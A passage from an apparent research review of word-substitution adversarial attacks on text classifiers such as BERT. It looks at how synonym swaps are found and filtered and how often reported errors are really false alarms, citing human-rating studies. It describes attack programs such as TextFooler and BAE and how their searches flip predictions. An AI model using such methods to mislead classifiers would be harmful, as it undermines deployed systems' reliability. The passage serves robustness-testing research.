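On average, each of the three sources supplied fewer than one sense-matched synonym per list, partly because most words have few synonyms. In the review above, even a perfect source could offer only "commend" and would have to fill the other 29 places with something else. The words a program uses are more informative than its full list, since it does not have to use every word on it. When TextFooler and BAE attacked BERT on the same news reports, fewer than 1% of the words they put in were sense-matched synonyms, and about 90% fell into the "anything else" group.

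These figures depend on WordNet as the standard of synonymy, and WordNet leaves out some good replacements. *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025) reports a similar problem in tests of word replacement, where the approved answers often omit words that suit the sentence. A synonym for another sense of the word can also be harmless. "I highly advocate it" is still praise, although Chiang and Lee's method would count "advocate" as a mismatch. The program that identified the senses could also have put a good synonym in the wrong category by mistake. WordNet can also supply bad replacements because, as Chiang and Lee acknowledge, even a synonym for the right sense may not go with the words around it.

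Still, missing synonyms are unlikely to make up most of the "anything else" group. TextFooler turned the spaceflight headline into "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline for Hummanitarian Spaceflight" and, later in the same report, turned a "manned rocket" into a "desolate bomb". Chiang and Lee did not ask people to judge this group, but they cite *BERT is Robust!* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021), whose human evaluation found that texts from TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE did not preserve the original meaning.

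Chiang and Lee measured how often swaps preserved meaning, though, and a swap can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. The altered headline is close to nonsense, but a reader can still tell from the word "Spaceflight" that the story belongs under science and technology, so a model that assigns it to sport is wrong. On a topic task, the share of swaps that keep the correct label is therefore probably higher than the 20.2% that preserved meaning.

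### Why searching makes bad swaps more common

Faithful swaps, which keep the original meaning, are probably less common among swaps that change a prediction than among swaps overall, because a model is more likely to change its prediction when the meaning changes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of swaps are faithful, and that predictions change on 2% of the faithful swaps and 30% of the unfaithful ones. Out of 1,000 swaps, 200 are faithful and produce 4 changed predictions. The other 800 produce 240. Faithful swaps are then responsible for 4 of the 244 changes, or 1.6%. In general, if f is the share of faithful swaps and p and q are the rates at which faithful and unfaithful swaps change the prediction:

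share of changes due to faithful swaps = fp / (fp + (1 − f)q)

A better source of candidates helps, but less than one might expect. With the same invented rates of 2% and 30%, the results per 1,000 swaps are:

| Faithful swaps | Changes from faithful swaps | Changes from unfaithful swaps | Faithful share of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 240 | 1.6% |
| 80% | 16 | 60 | 21% |
| 90% | 18 | 30 | 38% |
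| 98% | 19.6 | 6 | 77% |

Even when 90% of swaps are faithful, most of the changed predictions come from the unfaithful 10%. The imbalance is greater for a more reliable model: if it changes its prediction on only 0.5% of faithful swaps, the share of changed predictions that come from faithful swaps falls from 38% to 13% in the 90% row.

This happens even if the tester tries only one swap per text, but a search repeats the selection many times. TextFooler queried BERT an average of 166 times for each film review of only about 20 words. It stops when the prediction changes, so the finished examples do not show how many faithful swaps the model handled correctly before that. It also replaces more words when the model is harder to mislead. In news reports, it replaced 15.2% of the words when attacking a simpler network and 22.0% when attacking BERT.

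In one of Jin and colleagues' experiments, looser replacements made predictions easier to change. When they switched off the check that kept altered sentences similar to the originals, BERT's accuracy on the attacked film reviews fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, even though the program replaced fewer words. Without the check, the program could replace "expressive" with "diction", for example.

In Chiang and Lee's counts, however, the search does not seem to have reduced the share of sense-matched synonyms, which made up about 0.7% of the candidates from embeddings and 0.8% of the words that TextFooler finally used. The filters may have offset the effect of the search, or the effect may lie within the large "anything else" group, where some words are much worse than others. The real size of the effect is therefore uncertain, and the invented rates are not an estimate of it. The 1.6% is also not an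 estimate of how many changed predictions are real errors, because an unfaithful swap can still preserve the label.

Recent tests still search through many edits per text, and each edit is another chance to change the correct answer. *LBA* (2026) presents a program that looks for synonym swaps that change a model's prediction, and defines a high-quality result by its fluency and its similarity to the original. Using a large language model to write the swaps does not avoid this problem if the tester keeps asking for new ones. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) describes a method in which a language model replaces words with synonyms and tries again, up to twenty times, until the tested model answers incorrectly.

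Faghih and colleagues did not search for rewrites that would make a model fail, so their test avoids this repeated selection. But the rewrites that changed an answer may still be less faithful than the full set, for the reason in the table. To find out how many changed predictions are real errors, a tester should have people read the rewrites that caused them, because a random sample of all the rewrites will probably overstate how faithful those are.

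## Filtering the edited sentences automatically

Testers rarely have time to read thousands of edited texts, so most programs pass each edit through one or more filters. Each filter scores the edit and rejects it if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold.

### Word vectors and opposites

The filter that needs the least computation compares the original word with its replacement, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Ordinary embeddings are poorly suited to this because they are based on the words that surround each word in text. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" appear in the same surroundings, so their embeddings are similar. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) give examples from GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings. The nearest neighbour of "east" is "west", and the five nearest neighbours of "expensive"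 include "cheaper" and "inexpensive".

Their remedy, counter-fitting, takes finished embeddings and adjusts them with lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It measures the distance between two words as d = 1 − cosine similarity, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. It then looks for new vectors that make the sum of three penalties as small as possible:

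- **Antonyms too close:** max(0, 1 − d) for each listed pair of antonyms. The penalty disappears once the two vectors are at right angles.
- **Synonyms too far apart:** d for each listed pair of synonyms. The penalty disappears only when the vectors point the same way.
- **Old neighbours drifting apart:** max(0, new d − old d) for each pair of words that started out close together.

Suppose that "expensive" has an initial similarity of 0.8 to "cheap" and 0.7 to "pricey". The distances are 0.2 and 0.3, so the antonym penalty is 0.8 and the synonym penalty is 0.3, for a total of 1.1. If the adjustment changes the similarities to 0.1 and 0.9, each penalty falls to 0.1. The third penalty discourages adjustments that achieve this by scattering the other words that were near "expensive".

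Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 pairs of antonyms and 31,828 pairs of synonyms, and the adjustment took less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "east" were "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly", and those of "expensive" no longer included its opposites. In another set of embeddings, counter-fitting corrected eight of 17 word pairs whose similarity had been badly wrong, including five pairs that were on neither list.

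TextFooler and Alzantot and colleagues' program both use counter-fitted embeddings. Chiang and Lee tested how well similarity in these embeddings separates valid replacements (synonyms for the sense in context) from several kinds of invalid ones. A filter based on this similarity accepts words that score above a threshold. Their measure summarises the filter's precision, the share of accepted words that are valid, across all levels of recall, the share of valid words that are accepted. A perfect filter scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

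| Valid synonyms compared with | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms for another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The filter is therefore good at removing antonyms and unrelated words, though its antonym score is probably too high. Chiang and Lee took their antonyms from WordNet, which had also supplied antonyms for the counter-fitting, so their test largely used pairs whose vectors had already been moved apart. Words can also reverse a judgement without being dictionary opposites. For example, TextFooler's filters let it replace "riveting" with "baffling".

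The score of 0.627 reflects a more basic limit. Each word has a single vector, so "recommend" and "urge" are equally similar in a film review and in travel advice, and no threshold can accept the swap in one and reject it in the other. The lowest score, 0.433, is worse than guessing because a word's vector tends to be closer to those of its other forms, such as "recommends" for "recommend", than to those of its synonyms. Raising the threshold therefore tends to remove synonyms before it removes changes of tense or number.

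Cosine similarity is still not a reliable test for opposites, even in larger language models. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) compared pairs of synonyms and antonyms at several layers inside such models. In one of them, Pythia, a modest difference in cosine similarity at the first layer vanished in later ones. Small classifiers trained on the models' internal activations could still tell the two relations apart, so the activations contain information that cosine similarity misses. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also trains a classifier, which sorts Turkish word pairs into synonyms, antonyms and co-hyponyms (members of the same category). *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) gives "cat" and "dog" as co-hyponyms that can look as similar as synonyms. A classifier of this kind could replace the similarity threshold,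 but if its only input is the two words, it cannot determine which sense the sentence requires.

### Comparing whole sentences

A sentence encoder turns a sentence into one list of numbers, so a filter can compare the texts before and after an edit and, in principle, take context into account. TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder on a window of seven words on either side of the swap, and Chiang and Lee list its threshold as 0.878. BAE compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original, so a text can move a little further from the original with each swap and never fail the check.

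To test the encoder, Chiang and Lee took news reports that TextFooler had altered and replaced one to ten of those same altered words, using one kind of replacement at a time. Similarity fell as they changed more words. Other forms of the original word scored highest, but antonyms scored about as high as synonyms, and synonyms for the wrong sense scored as high as those for the right one. Even random common words left the similarity at roughly 0.80 or more, while attack programs often set the threshold at about 0.85 or lower. The scores probably stay high because developers seldom train encoders on pairs of sentences that differ by only a word or two, so the many shared words dominate the score.

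Chiang and Lee also tried two small encoders fine-tuned on human ratings of sentence similarity. On average, both separated antonyms from synonyms better than the Universal Sentence Encoder did, though the one they examined for word senses still could not separate right senses from wrong ones very well. Two of the highest-ranked general-purpose encoders were no more useful than the Universal Sentence Encoder, while one of the small encoders carried a warning that its embeddings were of low quality. A high general ranking is therefore a poor guide to how well an encoder will filter word swaps.

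Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) compared newer models in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write sentences around 1,200 chosen words, then replace another word in each sentence with a synonym or an antonym. They measured the angle between the embeddings of the original and edited sentences, where a wider angle means less similarity. In the table, SimCSE and SBERT are dedicated sentence encoders, and the other models are general language models.

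| Model | Average angle, synonym swap | Average angle, antonym swap |
|---|---|---|
| SimCSE | 9.4° | 21.0° |
| SBERT | 18.1° | 27.2° |
| OLMo | 13.8° | 18.7° |
| LLaMA 3 | 12.4° | 17.0° |
| OpenELM | 8.6° | 9.9° |

SimCSE separates the two kinds of swap best, and OpenELM hardly separates them at all. But even SimCSE's average angle for antonym swaps, 21°, corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.93, which would pass TextFooler's threshold of 0.878 (about 29°). A tester who changes the encoder therefore needs a new threshold too. The averages also don't show how much the two groups overlap. If they overlap a lot, any threshold will let through some antonyms or reject some synonyms.

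Long sentences make the problem easy to see. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) uses the SONAR encoder to compare a sentence saying that more funding "may be available" for certain grants with a version saying it "may very well be available". Their similarity is 0.96. Negating one of the two sentences raises it to 0.98. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares the effects of negation and harmless noise across several encoders, and finds that only some can tell a changed meaning from an unchanged one. A tester can run the same kind of check on a few dozen known synonym and antonym swaps before using an encoder to filter thousands.

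### Grammar checkers

LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program, combines thousands of handwritten rules with statistics on unusual word sequences. Morris and colleagues ran it on 3,115 texts edited by TextFooler and by Alzantot and colleagues' program. It found more errors after the edit than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the other program's. Many were mistakes that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick" and "i can't compares". The number of plural words following "a" or "an" rose from 20 to 294.

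But LanguageTool misses many wrong verb forms. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news reports in which it had found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per report, using rules meant to make the sentences ungrammatical. LanguageTool then reported an average of 0.97 errors per report. One text that it passed contained "Michael Phelps winning the gold medal in the 400 individual medley", where the original had "won".

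Even a grammar checker that caught every error would not ensure that the original label still applies. It would accept "A baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which contains no grammatical mistake, and reject "Michael Phelps winning the gold medal", which is still clearly about sport. A grammar checker mainly keeps the edited texts natural, which matters if the tester wants to know how a model handles ordinary writing.

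### TextFooler with stricter thresholds

Morris and colleagues used word similarity, sentence similarity and grammar checks to see how often TextFooler would succeed if people agreed that its edits preserved meaning. They first paid workers to rate their agreement that an edit preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and those of Alzantot and colleagues' program averaged 2.70. Morris and colleagues proposed a minimum rating of 4, or "agree".

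Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to choose the thresholds. Workers saw pairs of words and rated whether replacing one with the other generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. From these ratings, Morris and colleagues set the minimum word similarity at 0.9. TextFooler's minimum was much lower, at 0.7 according to Jin and colleagues or 0.5 according to Morris and colleagues. Keeping the word threshold fixed, they generated edits at five sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, had people rate 100 edits at each, and chose 0.98. They measured sentence similarity with a BERT-based encoder, so this figure does not apply to the Universal Sentence Encoder. They also rejected any edit that added an error LanguageTool could detect, but did not change the search itself.

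The table gives the results against BERT. IMDB and MR contain film reviews (single sentences in MR), and Yelp contains reviews of businesses. SNLI and MNLI are entailment datasets, and Morris and colleagues did not collect ratings for them. Each of the last three columns gives the success rate with one filter removed and the other two kept.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, before → after | Attack success, before → after | No word filter | No sentence filter | No grammar filter |
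|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| MR | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | 94.5% → 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |
| MNLI | not rated | 95.1% → 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% | 15.4% |

The word filter affected the success rate most, and the grammar filter had very little effect. On IMDB, removing the word filter raised the success rate slightly above that of the original TextFooler, even though the sentence filter still required a similarity of 0.98. The stricter filters also made the edits harder to spot. When workers guessed whether a sentence from MR was real or computer-altered, their accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, where chance is 50%.

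The drop in success suggests that most of TextFooler's original successes relied on loose replacements. But it does not measure the share of false alarms, because strict filters also reject good edits. Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen attempts on MR. The original program succeeded on nine of them, and the adjusted program on one. The stricter filters rightly blocked a change from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which turned a complaint into something closer to praise. They also blocked a change from "passable" to "presentable" in "this could be a passable date film". BERT had switched from negative to positive on that edit, although the praise is about equally faint in both versions, so the stricter test seems to have missed a real error.

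Filters can also distort comparisons between attack programs. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for their program, but the difference came from TextFooler's looser filtering. When Morris and colleagues applied the same filters to both, the search of Alzantot and colleagues succeeded more often (12.0% against 10.6% on MR under the strict filters).

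Chiang and Lee object that the strict thresholds favour other forms of the same word, as expected from those forms' score of 0.433. They add that LanguageTool then fails to catch the bad grammar. In one of the adjusted program's edits, "Recall Vote" became "Recall Voted" and "world oil market" became "world oil marketed". It found some real synonyms too, such as "wares" for "goods". The pair of reviews with "film" and "films", in which BERT plainly erred, also came from this program.

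Edits like these usually keep the correct label, so a changed prediction is still an error. But the error is in handling grammar or plurals, and reporting it as a weakness with synonyms misdescribes it. A low success rate may mean that the model is robust, or that the filters left almost no edits to try. Reporting how many texts had at least one permitted edit would help distinguish these explanations.

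### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model can check whether two texts say the same thing, since each should then follow from the other. Such models learn partly from pairs that people have labelled as contradictions, so they should be better than a sentence encoder at catching opposites. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, use the lower of the two probabilities as the score:

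score = min(P(original entails edited), P(edited entails original))

Checking only one direction would let through edits that add or remove information. If "dog" becomes "poodle" in "A woman is walking her dog", the edited sentence entails the original, perhaps with a probability of 0.98. The probability that the original entails the edited sentence might be only 0.05, so the score is 0.05.

Chen and Besenk tested small classifiers of film reviews, news and software issue reports. Their program removed or weakened a word that strongly influenced the prediction, or inserted a distracting word. In one setting, deleting the most influential word changed DistilBERT's prediction on 17.57% of film reviews, and filtering reduced this to 1.71%. When a language model rewrote the sentence instead, the rate was lower before filtering (7.10%) but higher afterwards (2.54%).

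The acceptance threshold was very low, at 0.08, so an edit could pass even if the entailment model assigned a probability of over 90% that one text did not follow from the other. Morris and colleagues had based their thresholds on human ratings, but Chen and Besenk used an algorithm that looks for a bend in the curve of how many changed predictions remain at each threshold. They acknowledge that choosing the threshold from the results could introduce bias.

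At least one of their illustrative examples has a doubtful score. "It provides a fresh perspective" becomes "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and the edit scores 0.65, which would easily pass the filter. But the original does not entail the edited sentence, because nothing in it implies that the perspective is terrible, and many readers would no longer call the comment positive.

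Human judgements give a better idea of how the filter performed. People judged that 245 of 297 edits had kept the correct label. The filter accepted 179 of these and rejected the other 66, about a quarter of the good edits. It also accepted 10 of the 52 edits that had changed the label. Filtering therefore reduced the share of edits with the wrong label from 17.5% to 5.3%. The table's headings appear to swap the two kinds of mistake, but the reported precision of 94.7% fits only the counts as given here.

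That is a clear improvement, but 5.3% is still a lot when real failures are rare. With the program's best method of choosing words, edits written by a language model had an average success rate of 3.70% after filtering. If the classifiers responded correctly to most of the edits that had changed the label, false alarms could account for much of that 3.70%. The human sample can't show whether they did, because it covered several kinds of edit and was not limited to changed predictions. Chen and Besenk describe the surviving cases as candidate failures, not confirmed errors.

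Their program also checks fluency using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model, here GPT-2, predicts a text. It compares the edited text with the original:

shift = log(perplexity of edited text / perplexity of original text)

The program rejects an edit if the shift exceeds 0.3, meaning that perplexity has risen by more than about 35%. Measuring the change avoids penalising a text that was unusual to begin with. But this check caught only 29 of the 95 edits that people found unnatural.

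Like other checks on meaning, two-way entailment is too strict when the model under test sorts articles by topic. If the model under test is an entailment model, the filter may make the same mistakes as that model.

### Language models as judges

A tester can also ask a large language model to judge an edit, and can ask whether the label still holds instead of whether the meaning is the same. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counted an edit as harmless if it neither changed the expected answer nor removed information needed to find it. By this standard, 99.8% of the judged edits, which included typos, extra spaces and paraphrases, were harmless. GPT-4o both wrote and judged the paraphrases, so it could have overlooked its own mistakes, although people also checked paraphrases.

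Such judges often agree closely with people. For *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), five annotators assessed 1,072 pairs of reworded questions, and their answers matched the automatic check on 96.9% to 98.0% of pairs, depending on the dataset. But agreement can be high because nearly all the pairs are good. If 97% have the same meaning, a judge that always answers "same" will agree with people 97% of the time. The annotators assessed rewordings that the check had kept, so the figures do not show how many good ones it had rejected.

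Judges seem to do worse on edits found by a search. *SECA* (2025) presents a program that searches for rewordings that lead a model to give false answers, and uses a language model to judge whether each rewording is equivalent to the original. The judge accepted every rewording that either of two annotators accepted. But one annotator rejected about 23% of the rewordings that the judge had accepted, and the other about 32%. The results of a search can therefore include the judge's mistakes as well as the model's.

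Some of the disagreement comes from unclear cases. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Cohen's kappa on 150 examples was 0.680 and 0.639 between the judge and each of two annotators, and 0.634 between the annotators. The judge therefore agreed with each annotator about as much as the annotators agreed with each other.

The judge in Tran's *perturber*, a tool from IBM, was Llama-3.3-70B, which found that 74% of word-level edits kept the same meaning. This is weak evidence about synonyms, because synonym replacement is only one of the 15 kinds of edit in that category, and most of the others change spelling, spacing or punctuation. Tran also applied the edits to just six inputs, and says the results show that the method works, not how well each kind of edit preserves meaning. However, the judge found the same meaning in only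 15% of the edits that Tran had marked as changing the content or task, so it did not simply approve everything.

At least one of the judge's published verdicts looks wrong. The judge marked "What is the capital of France" as having the same meaning as an edited version that begins "Why did the capital of France". The table cuts off the rest of the edited question, but a question that starts with "Why did" is very unlikely to ask for the name of a city. Tran also prints twelve exam questions whose edits the judge approved, and those verdicts look sound. For example, "What best describes skin?" became "Whaft best describeSS skin?", which a reader can still understand. But these twelve edits involve typos, stretched words, extra spaces and mix-ups such as "off" for "of". None replaces a word with a synonym, so they do not test whether the judge can tell a close synonym from a loose one.

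## Asking people whether the meaning or the label survived

Automatic filters let bad edits through and reject good ones, so many testers also ask people to judge the edits. Testers may ask whether the original and edited texts are similar, whether the edit preserved the meaning, or which label fits the edited text. Answers to these questions can differ greatly, even for edits from the same program.

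### How the question changes the answer

When Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler, they had two native English speakers compare 100 film-review sentences and 100 entailment examples with their edited versions. The judges called each pair similar, ambiguous or dissimilar. Scored as 1, 0.5 and 0, these answers averaged 0.91 for the film reviews and 0.86 for the entailment examples.

However, two sentences can be similar without meaning the same thing. The film-review sentences had about 20 words, and TextFooler replaced about 15% of those words, so a typical pair still shared about 17. A reader could fairly call the two sentences similar even if one of the three new words had turned praise into a complaint. Hauser and colleagues say that people will often call two long documents similar because they do not bother with the details.

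Hauser and colleagues therefore showed crowd workers only the words around each swap, with the original fragment above the edited one and the changed word highlighted. Workers rated their agreement with the statement "In general, the change preserves the meaning of the text fragment" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Other workers rated pairs of words without context. The swaps came from successful attacks on BERT, and each average rating covers 100 swaps.

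| Program | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Swaps rated at least 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

A rating of 5 means "somewhat agree", and even TextFooler's swaps mostly scored below that. PWWS's ratings fell the most when workers could see the context, probably because a synonym for the wrong sense of a word can look fine until the sentence makes the intended sense clear.

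Workers can also misunderstand a question that seems clear. In a trial run, many agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning. Hauser and colleagues then added a note explaining that the question was about meaning, not about whether both words fit the same context. They also included test pairs, such as "help" and "hindrance" or "sofa" and "couch", and rejected work with strange answers.

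Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed people the full original and edited texts and asked whether the edited one preserved the meaning. People answered "no" (1), "somehow" (2), "almost" (3) or "yes" (4), and TextFooler's edits averaged 2.47. The table below converts TextFooler's scores from four studies to a 0–100 scale.

| Study | Question | TextFooler's score |
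|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Are the texts similar? | 91 |
| Morris and colleagues | Do you agree that the edit preserved the meaning? | 57 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Does the edited text preserve the meaning? | 49 |
| Hauser and colleagues | Does the highlighted change preserve the meaning? | 41 |

The studies used different texts and tested different models, so the wording of the question may not explain the whole range of scores. But two of them used the same collection of film reviews, MR, and their scores still differed, at 91 for similarity and 59 for preserved meaning. A statement that people found a program's edits acceptable therefore means little without the question they answered.

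### From single swaps to whole texts

Most edited texts contain several swaps, and one bad swap can spoil the whole text. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every swap in it is valid, which they define as an average rating above some threshold. They estimated the share of valid attacks with this formula:

share of valid attacks ≈ p(1)·v + p(2)·v² + p(3)·v³ + …

Here v is the share of valid swaps, and p(1), p(2) and so on are the shares of edited texts with one swap, two swaps and so on. For TextFooler, v is 24%, so a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid. With three swaps the chance is 0.24³, or 1.4%, and with five it is 0.24⁵, or 0.08%. Nearly all the valid attacks should therefore be texts with one or two swaps.

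With the threshold at 5, Hauser and colleagues estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks were valid. The figure was slightly lower for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE.

The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent, so one valid swap doesn't change the chance that the next is valid. In practice, valid swaps may cluster in some texts. A plainly written review may have close synonyms for many of its words, while a technical report may have almost none. The table shows how much this could matter if 24% of swaps are valid. In the middle column, each valid swap raises the chance that the next is valid to 60%, an invented figure. In the last column, the swaps in a text are either all valid or all invalid.

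| Swaps in the text | Independent | Partly linked | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 8.6% | 24% |
| 5 | 0.08% | 3.1% | 24% |

Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false but think it makes their estimate too high. Three of the four programs choose the last swap to keep the sentence as similar as possible, so it tends to be milder than the earlier ones. Using the average for every swap then overstates the chance that all of them are valid. For example, if two swaps have a 10% and a 38% chance of being valid, the chance that both are valid is 3.8%, but using their average of 24% for each gives 5.8%. They also expect people to judge a sentence with several changes more harshly, even if each change would be acceptable alone.

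Both points are reasonable, but neither rules out clustering, and nobody in the study rated whole texts. Even in the all-or-nothing case, about three quarters of TextFooler's edited texts would contain a swap that people did not accept. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that most successful attacks changed the meaning, but the published range of 96% to 99% is much less certain.

### Which label readers choose

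A tester can avoid asking people about meaning by having them do the model's task. Dyrmishi and colleagues did this with film and business reviews that nine programs had edited. Every edit used had changed a classifier's prediction. The 378 participants each labelled five edited and five unedited texts as positive or negative. The texts appeared one at a time in mixed order, and nobody saw two versions of the same text.

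Participants gave the edited texts the dataset's label 71.86% of the time, compared with 88.78% for the unedited texts. People can disagree with the dataset's label without an edit, because some reviews are mixed, some labels are wrong, and some people misread or click the wrong button. The same things can happen with edited texts, so the edits did not necessarily change the correct label in the other 28.14% of cases.

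A rough correction is possible. Suppose that edits reverse the correct label in a share c of the texts, and that readers depart from the correct label as often as they did on unedited texts, 11.22% of the time. They will then give a reversed text its old label only by mistake, so:

0.8878 × (1 − c) + 0.1122 × c = 0.7186

The solution is c = 0.22, so the edits reversed the label in about 22% of cases, not 28%. The overall figure would also fall to 71.86% if 44% of the edited texts were nonsense and readers guessed, matching the dataset's label half the time. Dyrmishi and colleagues offered readers only "positive" and "negative", so their labels cannot distinguish these explanations. The difference matters to a tester because a meaningless review, unlike a reversed one, has no correct label for a model to predict.

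The overall figure also depends on how Dyrmishi and colleagues chose the texts. They balanced the nine programs and included lightly and heavily edited texts in similar numbers, so 71.86% is not the rate for a typical run of any program. The results for each program are more useful:

| Program | Readers gave the dataset's label | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov and colleagues' program | 86.8% | 2.09 |
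| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| Alzantot and colleagues' program (faster version) | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| Zang and colleagues' program | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| Unedited texts | 88.78% | – |

Readers did little better than chance on texts from BAE and CLARE, which both take their replacements from a masked language model. Results for the top four programs did not differ significantly from those for the unedited texts. But the study collected only about 210 answers per program, so it could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

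### Why TextFooler fails on meaning and passes on labels

Hauser and colleagues estimate that only about 4% of TextFooler's successful edits preserve the meaning. But in a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers gave the right label to 85.9% of the texts TextFooler had edited. Both results can be correct, because a text can lose much of its meaning and keep its label.

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a swap that changed a sentence's meaning but not the review's overall sentiment. A reviewer is amazed that big stars appeared in "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen". TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", and the classifier's prediction went from negative to positive. People who read the edited review gave its sentiment an average rating of 1.0 on a scale from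 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The sentence comes from a longer review, and the rest of the review must have made the writer's opinion plain. The classifier's new prediction was therefore wrong.

Hauser and colleagues reject a whole text for a single bad swap, while a reader choosing between "positive" and "negative" can still rely on the other words. The two measures also differ in the score expected by chance. A reader who guesses will label half of the texts correctly, but random words will almost never preserve the meaning.

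Differences between the two studies' texts could explain part of the gap, but the table from Dyrmishi and colleagues shows the same pattern within one study. TextFooler's edits scored 2.47 for meaning, about halfway between "somehow" and "almost", though most kept their label. Edits from PWWS and from Kuleshov and colleagues' program both scored 2.09 for meaning, but readers gave the right label to 74.8% of one program's texts and 86.8% of the other's.

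For sentiment, a tester who discards every edit that changes the meaning will throw away many real errors. In other tasks, edits are more likely to change the correct label. When Jin and colleagues had people label the original and edited texts, the labels agreed for 92% of the film reviews but only 85% of the entailment examples.

### False alarms among reported errors

In *AEON*, Huang, He and colleagues (2022) checked whether the meaning and the label survived the same edits. They ran four editing programs on five datasets covering sentiment, entailment and duplicate questions. Of the 8,000 edited texts, 3,262 produced a reported error. They sampled 100 of these from each dataset and had three people assess each one. These readers judged that 71% of the 500 edits had changed the meaning and 44% had changed the label, so by their judgment at least 27% had changed the meaning but not the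 label.

The paper describes these numbers incorrectly. It applies the 44% to all the generated texts, but the sample contained only reported errors. It also says that only 1,435 of the 8,000 texts revealed real errors, but 1,435 is 44% of the 3,262 reported errors, so it is the estimated number of false alarms. The other 1,827 reports would be the real errors, or about 23% of all the edited texts. These totals are approximate because Huang and colleagues sampled the same number of reports from each dataset, regardless of how many it had produced.

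The 44% may also be too high. In an entailment task with three labels, an edit can change the right answer from "entailment" to "neutral" while the model switches to "contradiction". Huang and colleagues would count this as a false alarm because the right label changed, even though the model's new answer is also wrong.

They also did not have people label the unedited texts. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) did this for similar datasets in *Adversarial GLUE*, comparing the majority vote of trained crowd workers with the dataset's label on 100 unedited texts per task. The vote differed from the label on 5% of film-review sentences and 15% of examples from MNLI, an entailment dataset. Some of the 44% could therefore be disagreements that existed before any edit.

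Huang and colleagues may have come across mislabelled originals without recognising them. In 66 of the 500 edits, readers chose a new label but said that the meaning had hardly changed. They found this contradictory and had two experienced annotators look again. But readers would also respond this way if the dataset's label was wrong from the start, because they would reject it for both versions. Asking people to label the originals would have shown whether this was the cause.

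They use these human judgements to evaluate an automatic score, also called AEON. It compares the full original and edited texts, and also the few words around each swap, so that the unchanged words do not hide a bad replacement. Whole-text similarity makes up 70% of the overall similarity score, the average similarity around the swaps 20%, and the lowest similarity around any swap 10%. Changing "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece" to "a terrible, naturally dramatic piece" scored 0.58, below the sentiment threshold of 0.87. A separate score measures naturalness by hiding each word and checking how readily BERT predicts it. Filtering with both scores reduced the share of false alarms from 44% to 26.2%. Huang and colleagues seem to have chosen the thresholds on the same 500 edits, so the filter may do worse on new ones.

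### When people write the swaps

People might choose synonyms better than programs do. Mozes and colleagues gave 43 crowd workers film reviews and asked them to mislead a classifier by replacing individual words without changing the meaning or breaking the grammar. The workers could see which words influenced the classifier and how each swap changed its confidence. They had to submit at least 15 rounds of changes for each review.

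They changed the prediction on 48.8% of the 170 reviews. Other people then rated the sentiment of the edited reviews. The table shows how often an edited review kept its original sentiment, split by whether the edits had changed the prediction.

| Who made the edits | Prediction changed | Prediction unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| People | 58% | 90% |
| Alzantot and colleagues' program (faster version) | 86% | 98% |
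| BAE | 82% | 97% |
| TextFooler | 93% | one review only |
| Zang and colleagues' program | 82% | no reviews |

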